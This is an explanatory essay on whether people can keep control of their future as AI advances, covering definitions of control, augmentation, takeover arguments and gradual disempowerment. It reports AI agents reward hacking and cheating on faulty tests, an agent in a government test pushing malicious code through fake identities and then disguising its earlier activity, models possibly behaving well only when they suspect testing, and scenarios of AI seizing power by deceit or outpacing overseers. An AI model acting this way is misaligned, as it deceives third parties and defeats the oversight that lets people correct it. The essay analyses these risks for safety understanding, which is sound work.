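# Human Augmentation or Digital Successors: Can Humanity Keep Control of Its Future?

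## What would it mean for humanity to keep control?

Human augmentation means making people more capable by giving them tools and advisers, changing their biology, or connecting their brains to machines. A digital successor is a mind running on computers that takes over from humans in deciding the future. Both ideas are decades old and are based on the expectation that machines will do much of the thinking that only people used to do. With augmentation, people use that extra thinking to get more of what they want, and they continue to decide what happens to the Earth and beyond. With digital successors, the machines decide, whether people welcome this or cannot prevent it.

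The choice between human augmentation and digital successors is not clear-cut. A minister who signs whatever an artificial intelligence (AI) drafts still formally makes the decisions. A woman who copied her mind into a computer could be described as either an augmented human or a digital successor. Sorting out such cases requires defining a few terms and then explaining what control is.

### What AI can do in late 2026

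Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that the word can also mean AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program might read the code, try a change, run the tests and try again if they fail. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves want, and misaligned when it pursues something else.

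The leading systems of late 2026 are capable agents that still fall short of AGI. They improved quickly. Amadori and colleagues cite a measurement by the testing organisation METR, with data up to February 2025, in which the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete on their own doubled every seven months. Some systems now do every step of a job themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the self-driving car, which senses the road, decides what to do and steers, though the passenger still picks the destination. Agents also make mistakes, some of them large. In December 2025 an agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote an entire software environment at the cloud-computing provider Amazon Web Services, and the outage that followed lasted more than 13 hours.

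### Control as setting and reaching goals

People who warn of "loss of control" to AI often don't specify what humans would be losing. Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. Under this definition, someone who aims to travel faster than light is not in control, because the goal is impossible. Someone who aims to win an honest lottery is not in control either, even if the ticket wins, because luck is not a reliable method. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would come up whatever anyone did.

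Most writers on AI use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as a steady supply of food. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, people lose some control over justice even though no AI has gained any. But people might also keep control of what matters to them without commanding AI directly, much as a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without steering each sheep.

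Whoever sets a goal needs a means of reaching it, such as machines, employees, laws or habits. Chin and colleagues call the goal-setter an entity and the means a system, and they list four things the pair must have. They illustrate all four with a running example, a delivery company that wants parcels to reach their addresses on time and at a reasonable cost.

To keep control, humanity must be able to set goals and change them later. A delivery company, for example, might aim to get a truck through by evening. If bad weather closes the road, the company has to send the parcels another way, deliver them late or cancel the delivery. If it could not change its goal, it would keep dispatching trucks towards the closed road.

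Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Somebody has to notice the closure, choose a response, carry it out, and then notice what it changed. Deciding well takes a good model of the surroundings, a point that Chin and colleagues draw from a 1970 theorem in cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. Acting can be indirect, as when the company influences its drivers through rules and bonuses instead of steering the vehicles itself.

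A sound loop can still fail if the company lacks the capacity to meet whatever disturbs its plans. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requirement "requisite variety". If one truck breaks down, another can carry its load, but if an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company has lost control of timely delivery however well its managers decide. Capacity also includes speed, since a dispatcher who checked the roads only once a year would respond too late. Only capacity the company will actually use counts, which excludes spare trucks that its own rules keep in the garage.

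Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole wherever one affects the other. It doesn't matter to the company if a driver wants to learn the guitar at weekends. But if the driver wants to steal the cargo, the driver is in control and the company isn't, even though the driver can sense, decide and act perfectly well. A badly chosen measure can also cause misalignment. If the company pays a bonus for delivering everything in a day, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the right address, the driver can scan the barcode, keep the parcel and still earn the bonus.

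There is a tradeoff between capacity and alignment. Wide discretion helps drivers cope with closed roads but also gives them more ways to serve themselves, and strict rules reduce both. Chin and colleagues find the same tradeoff wherever one goal-setter works through others, though they allow that there are exceptions. This is a serious problem for any hope of staying in control with the help of powerful AI. If agents more capable than the managers replaced the drivers, the company could handle disturbances that would once have ruined it, but its future would depend on whether the agents' goals fit its own.

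The definition also has a formal version. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of a particular goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some system *s* available to it. It is in control without qualification only if *f* is "yes" for every pair of goal and system it picks. Hardly anyone would pass that stricter test for long if it were taken literally, and Chin and colleagues grant that absolute control does not exist. Control of particular goals is the more useful notion. An entity can have it for one goal and lack it for another, even when one goal serves the other.

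### At what level, and whose?

Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with operational goals (load this truck) at the bottom, followed by tactical goals, strategic goals, and finally ideals, which supply the reasons for the rest. Losing control of a lower goal need not mean losing control of a higher one. In their example, the *Titanic* could probably still have sailed on to New York with four watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have got the passengers there, though later.

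Humanity could hand over many decisions to AI and remain in control, provided it kept the right levels of decision-making. For organisations, Chin and colleagues suggest letting AI set operational goals, which people can check before or soon after anyone acts on them, but limiting it to analysis for strategic ones, because a bad strategic goal can go unrecognised for years. This division is sensible, but operational goals can gradually change strategic ones. Chin and colleagues note that a firm that keeps accepting AI-recommended targets for revenue and cost may drift away from what it values "without any single decision being clearly wrong".

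Keeping control also depends on who is supposed to have it, because the answers can differ for individuals, groups and the species. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On a test of fractions, they solved 57% of the problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. An employer that supplies the assistant permanently may gain capacity while its staff become less able to work without it. Similarly, a government can use AI to tighten its own control at its citizens' expense. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. According to 2025 figures quoted by Chin and colleagues, three companies supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses bought through programming interfaces, so a fault at one supplier could take control from many firms at once.

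The difference between a group keeping control and humanity keeping control grows as AI becomes more powerful. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about where AI leads into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and can neutralise every rival. That government or company would fully meet the definition of being in control, but most of humanity would not. Under the extinction doctrine, the builders lose control along with everyone else. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and political order, and people stay in the economy at least as owners and consumers.

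Humanity as a whole is the hardest case for the definition. Chin and colleagues write that it has "no defined locus of authority", and nobody designed its control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people through markets, culture and institutions. It comes closest to setting them deliberately with something like the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Some writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Others, including the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only nudge it. Chin and colleagues reply that reliably nudging a system towards what one wants is already control, though imperfect.

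That reply seems right, but it leaves humanity with modest control. One test of that control is whether people could still bring about a different future if most of them came to want one. Today they sometimes can, slowly. A takeover, in which AI systems seize control by force, deceit or manoeuvre, would end that ability. So could gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

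### Partners and heirs

The idea of keeping people in charge by making them more capable is as old as interactive computing. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider stated it early and carefully in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which compared the coming partnership to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence included a log of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85% of the time he had classed as thinking was spent getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.

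Licklider distinguished symbiosis from both "mechanically extended man" and automation. In the first, the machine only extends the arm or the eye. In the second, the people who remain do whatever engineers have not managed to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". His central promise was that people would set the goals, but he qualified it with "at least in the early years" and was willing to concede most thinking to machines alone in the distant future. Symbiosis belonged to the period before then, and he guessed that people might have fifteen years to use it, or ten, or five hundred.

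*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to do this through physical artefacts, language, working methods and training. He wanted to improve them together, as one system that includes the person, rather than improve the machine alone. In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, consults the handbook and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

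Engelbart thought people's effectiveness was probably limited by poor tools and methods, which could keep improving for a long time, rather than by native intelligence. Sixty years of computing support much of this. But his claim compares people with their own past, so we can't use it to predict how an architect with an excellent computer assistant would fare against a computer that no longer needed the architect.

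Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would equal humans within forty years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) described this forecast as humanlike performance on a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer by 2028. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they would pass culture from one generation to the next without human help. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this amounted to oblivion. The view that such a replacement would be acceptable or good is now called successionism.

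Yet Moravec saw the machines as more than rivals. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, he told *Wired* in 1995 that "We can change ourselves" and also build "Robot children". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) let readers decide whether humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself. The same talk describes a middle period, around 2050, in which people live as pensioners of robot industries. The robots think far better than people do but cannot vote. Voters set the taxes, and the law regulates the automated companies' software to keep the companies obedient. By Chin and colleagues' definition, those pensioners could be in control without working, as long as their votes still bound the machines.

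People still use Moravec's vocabulary. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) repeats an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated the guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead. The story is second-hand, but it shows how easily talk of improving people turns into talk of replacing them.

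### Four ways to keep people in charge

In several possible futures between Licklider's partnership and Moravec's heirs, humans, or minds descended from them, continue to make the decisions. These futures differ in who decides and how much humans have changed.

- AI stays a tool. People make every decision beyond the bounded task they have asked for, and they are the same people as before with better instruments.
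- Unmodified people rely on AI advisers. They make the final choice, perhaps on matters the adviser understands far better than they do, and what has changed in them is only what they know and how much they depend on the advice.
- Biologically enhanced people decide. Gene editing or the selection of embryos has made their brains more capable, and children who start life that way have to grow up before they can decide anything.
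- People joined to machines decide, through brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) or as whole brain emulations, computer simulations detailed enough to behave as particular people would. Part or all of the human is now a machine, so whether humans still decide depends on whether these minds count as human.

Each of these approaches addresses a different part of the definition. Tool AI deals with misalignment by giving the machine as little scope as possible for goals of its own, but this reduces capacity. Advisers improve people's sensing and deciding, but whoever frames the options also helps set the goals. Enhancement and brain interfaces are meant to raise the deciders' own capacity so that they can follow what the machines are doing.

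Some people already fund human enhancement for this reason. *Unnatural Selection* (Vesoulis, 2026) describes technologists and investors who back companies that aim to optimise human embryos, mainly against disease but also for traits such as intelligence. It presents this as a proposed answer to the danger of AI that nobody can control. Even if the method worked, it would at first enhance only some people, and the unenhanced majority might have no more control under enhanced humans than under AI.

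## How could AI systems take control from people?

AI systems could take control if they became much more capable than people and pursued goals that people did not intend. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop these systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. People could still set goals but could not reach any that the AI systems opposed.

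The best-known recent case for expecting this is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The general argument has five premises:

1. Companies build agents far more capable than people at planning and acting.
2. Training does not reliably give these agents the goals their developers intend.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and while nobody shuts the agent down.
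4. Agents that are able to take control for those reasons do so.
5. Agents that are in control and indifferent to people use up what people need.

If the first four premises hold, people lose control, and they may lose their lives if the fifth holds too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the whole chain. Doubts about each premise also compound, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about 33%. That is still very high for a catastrophe.

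### Why indifference would be enough

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives examples of things a very powerful AI might do for its own reasons that could kill everyone as a side effect. It might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, run operations that give off enormous waste heat, or make sure that nobody builds a rival AI. The argument does not require AI to hate anyone or to be conscious.

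People treat other species much the same way. A developer who drains a marsh has nothing against frogs. The frogs survive only if someone with a say cares about them or needs them, or if the developer can't get at the marsh. An AI that relied on people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive, but only until machines could do that work.

Extinction would take more than an AI's indifference to people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every group would fail to survive. Predicting a loss of control doesn't require that explanation, because people would already have lost control to an AI that kept everyone alive and comfortable but made every important decision and could not be removed.

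### Will companies build such agents?

Several companies say they intend to build superintelligent AI. The Argument's reviewer quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and notes that companies want AI employees that can work independently wherever human employees do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also assume, mostly without arguing for it, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about this assumption, because many people are imagining a much better chatbot. Making AI useful does push developers towards building agents, since answering a hard question well can require a research plan, several attempts and a way of recovering from errors. But planning for an hour to answer a question is different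 from wanting something for decades, and whether developers could build systems that only do the first is part of the later question of whether AI could remain a tool. The reviewer guessed that current projects would produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects and fall far short in others. The systems of late 2026 still fit that description.

### Does training produce the intended goals?

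Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing goals into it. An output can score well without being what the developers wanted. Exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a passing score is called reward hacking.

Reward hacking is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in one analysis of its cybersecurity tests that every model sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models cheated about as often as less capable ones, and AISI took this to mean that training methods matter a good deal. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem by changing how they train models, but making models more capable evidently won't remove it on its own.

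Tests of single agents may also not predict well how agents behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

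Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited cheating in these networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

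These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming problems with one faulty test, and relied mainly on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 obeyed the rule. Gaming a broken test is also far less serious than seizing power. But Vaid did establish a narrower result that is awkward for developers: a model that usually follows a rule when alone may break it among other agents, with no change to its training or to the rule.

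Other evidence is more reassuring. AISI gave two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, opportunities to sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Training gives models many of the habits developers want, but nobody yet knows whether those habits would survive in a much more capable agent with a real opportunity to take power.

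### Do most goals favour gaining power?

An agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task. So an agent might seek power as a means, even if it doesn't value power itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat this claim as conditional, since whether power helps depends on the agent's goal and constraints. An agent that wants only to sort a list in the next ten seconds gains nothing by taking over a government. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that for an agent to seek takeover rationally, it must choose a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and it must see a realistic chance of success. By that standard, today's agents could be safe because they don't want outcomes that takeover would serve or because they are too weak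 to try, and only the first reason would still hold as they improved.

In an AISI test in July 2026, an agent had the ordinary task of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, and pursued it by means that nobody had asked for. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted the task in 122 runs, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When challenged in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and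 AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. None of them tried to break out of the test environment into AISI's own systems, and AISI reported no attempt to resist shutdown. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents will deceive people to achieve a goal, but weak evidence that they seek lasting power.

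The agent may also have thought the people were fictional. In October, AISI (2026) investigated what had gone wrong with the model's alignment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

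Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. If the models behaved better only because they suspected a test, the improvement gives no assurance about what they will do outside one.

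### Would capable agents gain control?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people would not have meaningful control of a superintelligence. The paper defines such control as being able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that a government or company that built a superintelligence to gain power would lose power to it instead.

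AI systems could take control from people because of conflicting goals, speed and complexity. When a system's goals conflict with its overseers', the two compete for control, and the system would be faster and better at strategy. Speed and complexity cause problems even when the goals agree.

Suppose the delivery company from the previous section replaces its staff with agents that work fifty times as fast as its manager. During her eight-hour day, each agent does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. If she asks for a plan at nine and approves it at one, each agent has had time for five weeks of work in between. By then, the report she is reading about a road closure is out of date, and the agents have already rerouted the trucks and renegotiated the contracts.

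She can ask for summaries, but the agents decide what goes into them. She keeps the right to overrule a decision, but to know when she should, she would have to follow reasoning that took the agents weeks. The company may do very well if the agents' goals match hers, although they are effectively running it. But if their goals differ, they have weeks to prepare for each of her decisions, including a decision to switch them off.

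In the analogy, she could forbid the agents to act until she had approved each step, or have other agents check their work. Waiting for approval would lose most of the speed she wanted from them, and a competitor that did not wait could take her customers. Checking would work only if she could trust the checkers. So Aguirre's conclusion seems too strong as a claim about what is possible, but more convincing as a claim about what people would do under competitive pressure. Based on that conclusion, Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments stop companies from building such systems.

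People might not use the controls they have. The Argument's reviewer compares human plans for confining a superintelligence to a cookie raid planned by five-year-olds, and doubts that people would follow a good plan if they found one, because many already run AI-written code without checking it. An AI could also avoid fighting all of humanity at once. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that it could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

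*Precedents for the unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay on historical analogies, observes that the stronger party has often decided the future while the weaker lost all say in it. But *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to describe stable outcomes other than conquest among powerful agents. People have a real chance of such an outcome while they have something to bargain with, such as control of factories and electricity, but a much smaller one once AI systems can run those themselves.

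### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano's forecasts carry weight because he helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, he put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

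People could lose control of AI systems mainly because AI could advance so quickly. Christiano gives about a one in three chance that, unless developers slow down, AI will rapidly improve AI and reach superintelligence within a year. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems along the way. Slowing down partway through would be risky, because the companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the systems or the methods for building them. He also doubts that anyone can assess the risks well enough to notice in time that things are going wrong.

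If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano's two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists, so he does not regard the five premises as certain. These figures are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumptions behind these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

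Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between a system's capability, which is what it can do in a suitable setting, and its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Intelligence does not turn into power by itself, because somebody has to connect the system to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, and people can decline. They also doubt that unlimited intelligence would help much with some skills a takeover needs. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

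Adoption is also slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. In dangerous work, firms and regulators want proof that a system is reliable before they trust it with anything important. An agent that would cause a catastrophe to carry out an instruction would probably have mishandled many smaller tasks first, and nobody would give it more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore trust ordinary engineering safeguards more than alignment. These safeguards include giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs.

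The July 2026 incident partly supports them. A careful maintainer stopped the malicious code, and tighter limits on internet access would have prevented the attempt. AI capability is also advancing faster than its use. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed.

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, down from every seven. By then, public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This faster pace leaves less time to update safeguards that depend on experience with earlier models. In July, AISI's safeguards failed to keep up. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

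AI systems might be able to take control before hospitals and factories adopt them. The companies that build the most capable systems are also among their first users, and they can give agents wide access to internal research long before anyone else buys the product. Christiano argues that people could have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. AISI also warns of harm from agents that exceed their authority in internal research settings.

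Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, they agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The remaining dispute is whether the means of control can keep pace. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap at time *t* as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), the capability of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since society may have started with more capacity for control than it needed.

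Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone does not confer power. But this protects people only while the owners of the most capable agents withhold access from those agents, and the leading companies have incentives to grant it. Even if adoption were slow, people could still be gradually disempowered.

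## Could people lose control without a takeover?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI because each gained by doing so, and the AI systems might follow instructions throughout. The argument depends on AI being able to replace people at nearly everything useful they do, and on competition rewarding whoever lets it.

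Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why societies serve people as well as they do. People steer societies on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But economies, cultures and states also need human labour and thought, so a state that starved its workers or drove away its soldiers would weaken itself. The researchers think this dependence matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that did the work would remove the dependence. It would also weaken deliberate steering, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. The researchers claim only that present societies broadly give people what they want, largely because people are useful, not that these societies are just.

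### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade people to vote for a candidate, but whether that candidate would help create the society they want is much harder to measure. So as AI improved, police might bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would correct such failures for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them, and they would leave those to AI as well. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

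He called this "going out with a whimper". In his other scenario, "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from their failure. He was describing what happens if alignment fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its owner asked. He also thought the first scenario might not last long. In a comment on the essay, he wrote that robots might take over by force perhaps a year or so later, and that he had focused on the earlier period because people could still have done something then.

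### The economy

For over a century, payments for labour in the United States have stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues took both figures from 2024 data. The figures overlap because workers spend much of what they earn, and together they reflect an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. A café, for example, depends on customers with money to spend, and most of them earn that money by working.

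Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to new ones. AI might take over the new ones too, though a later section considers whether human work would keep some value. Firms would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI system in minutes, run it all night and pay no social security contributions for it. In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI and then sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so good wages early on would be little reassurance.

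"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two economic outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps on dividends or state payments, but have less and less influence on what the economy does. If an economy grew twentyfold while people's spending doubled, that spending would fall from 70% of the economy to 7%, and most firms would mainly serve other customers. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, and suppliers of food and housing move to more profitable business. Most people might be unable to afford rent even if entertainment were almost free.

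### Culture

Beliefs, customs, art and media have also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A group that adopted a sufficiently ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea failed with it. Many harmful ideas have spread anyway, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence limited the harm. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what circulated, an ideology could spread even if its human followers did badly or it had none.

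Their early example, a minor one, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot would slip into in 2023. Users' conversations with Sydney went viral and ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The episode is evidence that AI can carry a piece of culture, but much weaker evidence that AI would spread one that people disliked, because people's fascination made Sydney famous.

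The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people no longer understood or benefited from most culture, and that AI systems recruited them into ideological contests they could not follow.

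### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that this need helped people gain schooling and political rights, since employers wanted educated workers and armies wanted willing recruits. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders, but an AI security force might never refuse and might stop protests before they began.

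Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares them to governments that would live on AI revenue. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous, and their rulers provide citizens with a lot but give them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

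An invented example shows how a government's incentives could change. A country's economy produces $500 billion a year, of which $300 billion goes to wages and $200 billion to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and these rates stay the same throughout. AI then doubles the economy to $1,000 billion. Wages fall to $100 billion and profits rise to $900 billion, almost all of which now goes to AI firms.

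| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $90 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from profits | $30 billion | $135 billion |
| Wage taxes as a share of revenue | 75% | 18% |
| Extra tax if better schools raise wages by 12% | $10.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Extra tax if new power stations raise profits by 10% | $3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Revenue lost if a strike cuts the year's wages by a fifth | 15% | 3.6% |

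Suppose the schools and the power stations would each cost $10 billion a year. Before the change, only the schools pay for themselves. Afterwards, only the power stations do. The strike also loses most of its force, and the loss is greater than the table shows, because the earlier strike would also have stopped firms from making profits, while AI firms would keep working. If five AI firms of equal size earned all the profits, each would pay $27 billion in tax, nearly as much as all the workers combined, so a minister would be willing to talk to any of them.

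This government need not treat anyone badly. It collects $45 billion a year more than before, enough to give each of its ten million citizens another $4,500, and it may lose the next election if it closes the schools. But weakening elections no longer puts most of its revenue at risk, and citizens who live on state payments have more to lose by opposing it. The source of a government's revenue doesn't alone determine whether it stays democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its people heavily.

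Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the worse one, the state treats human decisions as a security risk, and nobody can understand the law without an AI's help.

### How one loss could lead to another

Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check. If firms stopped paying people, the state could tax the firms and share out the money, but they argue that people would then depend more on the state just as it had less reason to listen to them. Culture might restrain the state, but rich companies can spend money to shape culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades with both public attitudes and policy. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit calls such answers a shell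 game because each one, though reasonable by itself, moves the job of protecting people to another system that AI is also weakening.

These links could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can protect incomes, and people with incomes can pay for campaigns and newspapers. Whether the links help or harm people probably depends on how much influence people still have when the pressure begins.

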